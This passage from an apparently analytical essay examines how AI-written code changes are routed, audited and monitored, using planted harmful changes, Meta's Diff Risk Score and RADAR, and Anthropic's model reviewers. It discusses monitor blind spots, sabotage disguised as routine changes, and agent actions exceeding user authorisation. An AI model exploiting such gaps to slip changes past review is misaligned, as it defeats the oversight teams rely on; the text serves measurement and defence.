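In the example, the ranking leaves out 828 changes with medium scores, including about 2.8 of the 3.8 harmful changes it misses. A team that gave 16 of its 20 random audits to this group would expect to find almost three harmful changes a year instead of 0.4, and each find would have a weight of 52. The other four audits would cover 8,992 low-scoring changes, where a single find would have a weight of 2,248 and outweigh all the others combined. The team would therefore learn more about medium-scoring changes but even less about harmful changes that the monitor scores low.

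Unequal weights also reduce the information in a sample. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

These 20 audits have an effective sample size of about 5. If something occurred equally often at every score, they would measure its rate about as well as 5 audits of changes chosen with equal probability.

False alarms are also a problem when harm is rare. If auditors wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless changes as harmful, 1,040 random audits a year will produce about one false alarm, more than twice the number of real finds. A second person should therefore check every "harmful" verdict from a random audit before it enters the estimate.

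Random audits are still worth doing, because they could reveal a large failure. They just can't measure recall at this volume.

### Measuring recall with planted changes

Planted changes get around the shortage because the team decides how many harmful changes to plant. Someone outside the audit team writes them, submits them under ordinary task names, and keeps a private list. The merge system checks that list and refuses to merge anything on it, so a planted change does no damage if an auditor misses it. If the team audits some changes after merging, the queue can show a planted change as merged when it isn't. Auditors should know that some changes are planted, but not which ones.

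For each planted change, the team records the monitor's score, whether the queue selected the change for an audit, and whether the auditor noticed the harm. If the queue selects 80% of the planted changes and auditors notice the harm in half of those, people catch 40% overall. In that case, better auditing could raise the figure more than a better ranking could.

For a measured catch rate *r* based on *n* planted changes, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

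margin = 1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If the catch rate is near 60%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 planted changes, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 369.

The best way to spread the planted changes depends on where the expected harm is. In the example, the queue selects 90% of harmful changes in tier A, 67% in tier B and 60% in tier C. The table shows the margins, in percentage points, for three ways of spreading 200 planted changes over a year.

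| Planted in A, B and C | Margin in A | Margin in B | Margin in C | Margin for share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 140 (in proportion to all changes) | ±19 | ±13 | ±8 | ±12 |
| 67, 67, 66 | ±7 | ±11 | ±12 | ±6 |
| 100, 60, 40 | ±6 | ±12 | ±15 | ±5 |

Copying the natural mix of changes works badly because it puts only ten changes in the tier with most of the expected harm. An equal split is nearly as precise as the best of the three options and doesn't require estimating where the harm is. The equal split and the most precise option each use about three of the 200 weekly audits.

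With the last split, auditors would read about 154 planted changes a year, enough to estimate their overall catch rate to within about 8 percentage points. Each of ten auditors would see only about 15 of these, so their individual catch rates would have a margin of 25 points, which is too wide to compare auditors.

Planted changes may also keep auditors alert. Airports in many countries insert fictitious images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners immediately when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students looking for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding extra searches with a known target and feedback raised detection of the real targets without a significant rise in false alarms. When students looked for two different letters and the extra searches contained only one of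 them, detection of the other did not improve. A team that plants only deleted tests might therefore make its auditors better at noticing deleted tests but not weakened permission checks.

Planting harmful changes may not help reviewers catch more harm, even of the kinds a team plants. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. The stronger reason to plant changes is to measure how often reviewers catch them.

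### When planted changes are easier or harder than real harm

A catch rate on planted changes is more informative when the changes are realistic. A team that plants only textbook bugs could wrongly conclude that its monitor is perfect. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted textbook errors, such as a loop that ends one step early, every time. When spotting the bug required knowledge of the particular field, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Each experiment used only five functions.

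Anthropic's command classifier also did worse on real cases than on synthetic ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 real cases, the 95% interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, which may explain part of the gap. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A test case written from scratch is unlikely to include earlier messages that could be mistaken for permission.

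Planted changes can also be harder to spot than real harmful changes. A tester who knows how the monitor works may disguise them in ways that ordinary mistakes are not, so a team that plants only disguised changes will underestimate how many mistakes the queue catches. The team therefore needs to test accidents and sabotage separately and report a result for each. For accidents, it can start by rebuilding the changes behind past incidents in current code. It has no such record for sabotage, so that result shows only how the queue handles the kinds of sabotage its testers could think of.

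A pilot helps the team set how hard the planted changes are to find. Braz and colleagues ran 13 pilot sessions, partly to see how often people found the planted flaws. If everyone finds a planted change, or nobody does, it can't help the team choose between two versions of the queue.

The team also has to keep its test changes separate from those it used to calibrate the monitor, or the results will overstate how well the queue catches harmful changes. When Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, tested Anthropic's classifier, it withheld a set of cases from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier using other cases, the classifier caught about half of the withheld cases it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to these cases, so it treats the improvement as evidence that the stronger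 classifier would also do better on new attacks.

### Signs that the queue has stopped working

A new monitor or coding model can invalidate every earlier result. Before switching monitors, a team can run both on the same stored set of planted changes and compare the cases where they disagree. If the new monitor misses 20 changes that the old one caught and catches 8 that the old one missed, it is probably worse, since two equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. Testing a new coding model requires new planted changes, because its mistakes may look different from those in the stored set.

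**A shift in flag rates within one tier** is an early warning that requires no audits. In the example, tier C has about 74 high-scoring changes a week, and random variation will usually leave the number between 57 and 91. A count of 120 means something has changed in the code or the monitor. Tier A has only about five a week and could have anywhere from one to ten, so the team should add up several weeks before reacting. Pinterest alerts a named person when a weekly shift is larger than the smallest its sample can reliably detect. Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same items and had experts check the ones that affect the estimate most.

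If the monitor stopped recognising harmful changes, its catch rate on planted ones would fall. A steady flag rate is weaker evidence that the monitor still recognises harm, because harmful changes are too rare to affect that rate much.

**Incidents that trace back to unaudited changes** will happen even when the queue works as designed. In the example, when all 200 audits follow the ranking, about 3.7 harmful changes a week go unread, 2.8 of them in tier C. If auditors caught every harmful change they read, every incident would come from an unaudited change. The tier an incident comes from is more informative than the number of incidents, because the queue should leave a harmful tier A change unread only about once in 20 weeks. Two incidents from unread tier A changes in a month would be a strong sign that the scores or the tiers are wrong.

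An incident caused by an audited change suggests a problem with the audit rather than with how changes were chosen. The team can check whether the auditor had just approved many changes in a row, how long they spent reading this one, and whether the monitor's reasons pointed to a different part of the code. The team should also add a version of the change to the planted set, so that the set includes at least one case that a real auditor missed.

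## How Meta and Anthropic route changes, and what they have measured

Meta and Anthropic both merge some changes that no person has reviewed. Meta has published more measurements, many of them about its Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when it holds back changes because an outage would be especially costly. Before that, it held back changes to folders that experts had listed as risky. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) compared the experts' list with two statistical models on past changes. The list covered 27.3% of changes, so they set both models to hold back the same share.

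| How Meta chooses the 27.3% | Incident-causing changes held back |
|---|---|
| At random | 27% |
| Experts' list of folders | 38% |
| Model of each file's risk | 56% |
| Model of each change's risk | 61% |

The experts did only modestly better than chance. Neither model took the code itself as input. The file model relied mainly on whether earlier changes to a file had caused incidents and whether the file belonged to core code. It did at least as well as the change model when holding back up to 20% of changes. For audits of a small share of changes, a file's history was therefore at least as useful as facts about the change, such as its size.

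The comparison counts every incident equally, so it tests how well experts predict where incidents will happen, but not how well they judge where an incident would do the most damage. Harm weights depend on that second judgement.

Later versions of the score do read the code. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, fine-tuned a language model on a sample from about 855,000 past changes, 1,981 of which had caused incidents. The model reads each change's title, test plan, file names and edited lines. It learned to answer 1 for changes that caused incidents and 0 for the rest, and the score comes from the probabilities it gives those two answers. Abreu and colleagues decided against having a model write a numerical score because it might use the scale differently from one change to the next. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes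 a newer version with the same design, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Abreu and colleagues tested their model on 181,052 later changes from one part of Meta, 305 of which had caused incidents, and on changes from a second part with 160 incidents. They compared it with the regression model Meta was already using, which combined about a dozen facts about each change, its author and its files.

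| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by language model | Language model, second part of Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Flagging 10% of changes caught 42.3% of those that caused incidents, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 48%. At that rate, someone reading every flagged change would read about 140 for each one that caused an incident. Adams and colleagues give 60% for the same share flagged, but they use it as an example of how the score works and don't describe a test. Meta may also have improved the model since the test that found 42.3%, which used data from 2023.

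In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta used the regression model to hold back 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes merged and incidents fell by 52%. Other things may have changed between the two winters, so the model may not explain all of the improvement. Meta (2025) reports 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing which tests to run and who should review a change.

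### How RADAR decides what skips human review

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, is the system Meta uses to merge low-risk changes automatically. Adams and colleagues describe several versions of the process. A change written by an AI agent goes through these steps:

1. RADAR checks which tool and task produced the change. Meta has to have approved that source for automatic merging.
2. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and code that already needs extra reviews.
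3. It compares the change's Diff Risk Score with a threshold that depends on the source.
4. A language model reads the code and sorts the edits into safe and risky categories. The change passes only if every edit is in a safe category, the model finds no sign of risk, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. If the change passes, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

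A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. The safe categories include removing unused code, updating comments, and adding tests or logging. Signs of risk include bugs, security flaws, large structural changes and high complexity. The model reviewer can approve a large but trivial clean-up that simpler rules would stop. It can also catch a logic error in a small edit and stop the change. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model reviewer misses a harmful change, or how often it is right when its confidence is 8.

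Meta expresses the risk thresholds as percentiles. The 5th percentile is the strictest of the three, because only the safest 5% of changes qualify.

| Source of the change | Default risk threshold | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5th percentile | After merging, or none if it also passes stricter checks |
| AI source without special approval | 20th percentile | None |
| AI task with a strong safety record | 50th percentile | None |
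| Fixed program that makes the same kind of edit each time, without AI | None | None, because someone has already approved the program |

Parts of the company can choose their own thresholds. One part effectively ignores the risk score for AI-written changes and relies on the model reviewer.

Many of the AI-written changes come from preset tasks, such as fixing one kind of warning throughout the code, and each task has its own instructions. To qualify, a task needs 60 days without an incident, low rates of reverts and human rejections, and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta also sets a daily limit on each task's merged changes, ranging from 10 to 2,000, and blocks tasks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. It excludes tasks with "test" in their names so that people keep reviewing changes to the testing system.

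Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of merged changes, which determines how strong the evidence from a clean record is. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, 0.17% of changes caused incidents. A task would need nearly 1,800 merged changes without an incident before Meta could be 95% confident that the task's incident rate was below 0.17%.

### Fewer incidents among changes that skip review

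RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. Their median review time was 35% lower than that of human-reviewed changes. The paper reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

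RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents, and the Diff Risk Score alone could produce much of the difference. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the riskier half of changes caused 88.5% of incidents and the safer half caused 11.5%, so the safer half had about an eighth of the riskier half's incident rate. These changes went through Meta's ordinary review process, before RADAR. RADAR also excludes changes from sources with recent incidents, changes to sensitive code, and anything the model reviewer considers risky. This explanation fits the results, since the score predicts incidents and the gap is widest for incidents.

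The comparison therefore can't show that skipping human review is harmless. Meta reported that the incident rate for RADAR's changes was a fiftieth of the rate for other changes. If human review would have lowered it to a hundredth, then skipping review doubled the incidents from RADAR's changes.

Mockus and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Meta's older data, where changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. They explain that engineers recognise risky changes and ask more people to look at them, so the pattern doesn't show that reviewers cause incidents. For the same reason, we can't conclude from RADAR's results that reviewers don't prevent them.

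Adams and colleagues calculate the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. If none of those merged later, the rates among merged changes would be 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the comparison group's, which is still a large gap, and the revert rate would be just over half of the comparison group's.

Experts at Meta examined each incident among the reviewed changes. A badly worded footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This judgement bears directly on whether the missing reviews mattered, but the experts made it after the fact, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

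A better test would take changes that pass every check and send a random half to human reviewers anyway. If 0.17% of other changes cause incidents, and low-risk changes do so at a fiftieth of that rate, then about one low-risk change in 30,000 causes an incident. People would have to review well over a million low-risk changes to have an 80% chance of detecting that human review halves this rate. Reverts are more common, so counting them would allow a much smaller test. Planting harmful changes would also take far less effort.

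Meta also loosened RADAR's risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods. They conclude that safety stayed stable. The published totals can't confirm this because they combine both periods, which could hide a rise in incidents after Meta loosened the threshold.

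### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Meta has also tested giving risky changes more human attention, this time with random assignment. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week trial on 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5% by Diff Risk Score. The 7,981 changes in the control group went through ordinary review. For the other 7,813, Meta automatically assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

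| Outcome | Change compared with ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.09% |
| Final risk score below the threshold | +9.56% |
| Long comments | +9% |
| All comments | +6.18% |
| Number of versions | +4.89% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
| Time from submission to merge | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. If authors normally abandon 5% of risky changes, a 13.09% increase would bring that to about 5.7%. Some of the extra abandoned changes were probably harmful, but authors may also have given up on useful ones because of the added work.

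The fall in risk scores is hard to interpret because the score that triggered the extra review is also the outcome being measured. Code authors could see that their change was above the threshold, and lowering the score let them merge without the extra reviewer's approval. Some would have fixed a real problem, but others may have rewritten the code or its test plan in a way that lowered the score without making the change safer. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the final score is a model's output rather than observed harm.

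They don't report incidents, although the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a 40% fall in incidents (but not a 10% fall) if the rates in the 2023 test still held. At those rates, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes would have caused incidents, or about 70 changes in each group.

Reading time rose by less than 1%, surprisingly little given that the trial added a reviewer. The extra reviewer may have taken over work that someone else would have done, or approved the change after a quick look. The small increase is good for developers, but it suggests that adding a reviewer is a weak substitute for an audit. The trial combined the extra reviewer with the warning, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

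A second trial, on 5,372 changes in the riskiest 2.5%, kept the same process but gave more weight to recent work on the same files and with the same author when choosing reviewers. The recommended reviewers commented 9.94% more and approved 7.77% more changes, and total reading time rose by 10.79%. The total number of comments and the share of changes whose risk score fell below the threshold did not differ significantly. Choosing better-informed reviewers therefore seems to have increased reading, which matters for audits, but Meta has yet to measure whether it prevents incidents.

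### Anthropic's risk tiers and model reviewers

Anthropic routes changes by location more explicitly than Meta does. Clinton describes dividing Anthropic's code into risk tiers and keeping human review for regulated or critical code, including whole codebases where people must approve every change. For other code, several model reviewers read each change, each looking for one narrow kind of problem. They can look up past incidents, and they must write a proof that any problem they report is real. Changes are also checked with conventional scanning tools and with tests of basic rules, such as that one user can never read another's data.

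Anthropic logs the reasons for every automated approval, and people read a sample weighted toward risky changes. New model reviewers start with a trial period in which people must approve their comments. Anthropic's security team tries to get malicious changes past the model reviewers.

Narrow reviewers may share fewer biases and blind spots than identical reviewers would. Clinton argues that they don't share them, but Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors even among leading models from different companies.

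The company's practice has changed quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that approval was still a human decision. By October, the team that develops Claude Code was merging low-risk changes without human approval, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post. A classifier reads each change and gives it one of three ratings:

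| Risk | Examples | Human approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | 0 |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the model's standing instructions | 1 |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | 2 |

A second classifier can require a human reviewer even when the rating doesn't, and changes to some paths always need one. Any unresolved finding from the bug or security reviewers blocks the merge. New features usually go to Anthropic's own staff first, then to users in stages, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without releasing new code. The team aims for most changes to involve no more than one person, who may be the author.

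In November, Anthropic began offering a similar process to customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes Claude Approvals, an agent that applies a team's written policy about which changes it may approve. The policy is a file in the team's repository, and it belongs in the top tier because an edit to it could let many later changes merge without review. Anthropic advises most customers to start with a mode where the agent only observes.

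Customers also have to make sure a required approval comes from a person. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number. It recommends giving every path a human owner, requiring that owner's approval, and cancelling approvals when someone adds new code to the change.

### What Anthropic's figures leave out

The share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its model reviewers, but this doesn't measure how much harm the reviewers prevent. Anthropic also estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That is closer to a measure of recall, but Clinton doesn't say how many bugs there were or how many false alarms the reviewers would have raised.

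On the Claude Code team, the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that people reverted fell by more than 40%. Anthropic says its model review is only one layer of a broader process, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, and warns customers that the tools may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

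A lower revert rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. If merges doubled and the revert rate fell by 40%, reverts would rise by 20%. The rate can also fall because the mix of changes has shifted. If a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20 of them, its revert rate is 2%. If it then merges 1,000 documentation edits and reverts two, the overall rate falls to 1.1%, a drop of 45%, although the original kind of change is no less faulty. Separate revert rates for low-, medium- and high-risk changes would show whether a shift in the mix caused the drop.

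Anthropic hasn't published some figures that would help other teams, such as the share of automated approvals that people read, how often those people find something wrong, and how many of the security team's malicious changes get past the model reviewers. The share that people read is especially important because of the volume of changes. @IT reports that Anthropic's main repository was taking in more than 30,000 changes a day by September, up from about 2,500 in May. If half of those merged without human approval, reading 1% of that half would take 150 audits a day.

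If Anthropic gave every automatically approved change some chance of selection and recorded each change's chance, it could use its risk-weighted sample to estimate how much harm it misses. Clinton mentions neither step, although the logs he describes would make recording the chances easy. Adams and colleagues don't describe any random audits of the changes that RADAR merges.

### How both systems differ from a ranking by expected harm

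At both Meta and Anthropic, a change goes to a person if any of several checks flags it. This "either" rule selects changes without ranking them.

In the example week of 10,000 changes, a team could follow the same approach by sending people every change in tier A and every change in the other tiers with a medium or high score. Those 1,458 changes contain 96% of the expected harm. If the team had time for only 200 audits, picking them at random from the 1,458 would catch 13% of the expected harm, while picking the changes with the highest expected harm would catch 80%. A company with a system like RADAR can therefore keep its filters and add a ranking for the changes that remain. If RADAR approved 60% of all 10,000 changes, for example, people would still have about 4,000 to review.

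RADAR's looser threshold for sources with good records fits the expected-harm rule. If harmful changes are rarer from one source, a change from that source needs a higher suspicion score to reach the same probability of harm. But the difference between the thresholds should depend on how much rarer harmful changes are. Adams and colleagues don't explain how Meta chose the 20th and 50th percentiles.

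The Diff Risk Score would also need calibration before a team could multiply it by a harm weight. Abreu and colleagues trained the model on one incident-causing change for every five others, when the real ratio was about one in 430, so its raw probabilities are far too high. This doesn't matter while Meta uses percentiles. The score already partly reflects the stakes, because Meta counts only serious problems as incidents. The harm weight should therefore compare how bad incidents are in different places, or the ranking will count the stakes twice.

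Anthropic's rating combines likelihood and stakes in a single label, so a reviewer can't tell which of them made a change high-risk. Requiring two approvals for every high-risk change could also take up time that reviewers could use to prevent more harm elsewhere. Suppose a team required a second audit of every tier A change in the example, and each auditor noticed half the harmful changes. A second audit of a low-scoring change in tier A would prevent about an eleventh as much harm as a first audit of a high-scoring change in tier C. A second approval makes more sense for a very small set of critical code, or where both signals are high.

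### From accidents to deliberate harm

Almost all these results concern accidents, and a score trained on past incidents may not detect sabotage. In the 2023 test, 11.5% of incident-causing changes scored in the safer half, the half that can qualify under RADAR's loosest threshold. If the score were unrelated to sabotage, 50% of sabotaged changes would fall in that half. The share could be higher, because a saboteur has a reason to make a change look routine, and RADAR is designed to merge routine changes.

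A source's clean record is also weaker evidence about deliberate harm than about careless mistakes. It is good evidence about careless mistakes if the task and the model stay the same. But a model that behaves well in most circumstances can go 60 days without an incident, just as a model that always behaves well can.

Other parts of the two systems depend less on what past accidents looked like. RADAR's exclusions and Anthropic's always-reviewed paths require human review however harmless a change appears, which protects that code if the right paths are listed and the reviewer reads carefully. The model reviewers can detect kinds of harm missing from the incident record because they analyse what the code does. Anthropic's monitoring of agents' sessions can add evidence that isn't in the change itself. Staged releases and quick reverts limit damage of either kind, but only if someone notices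 it in time.

The attempts by Anthropic's security team to insert malicious changes are the most relevant test because they directly measure the response to deliberate harm. A published catch rate would be more informative about sabotage than either company's revert rate, provided the team also described how realistic the attempts were. If a team planted just 300 harmful changes and none qualified to merge without human review, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar changes would qualify.
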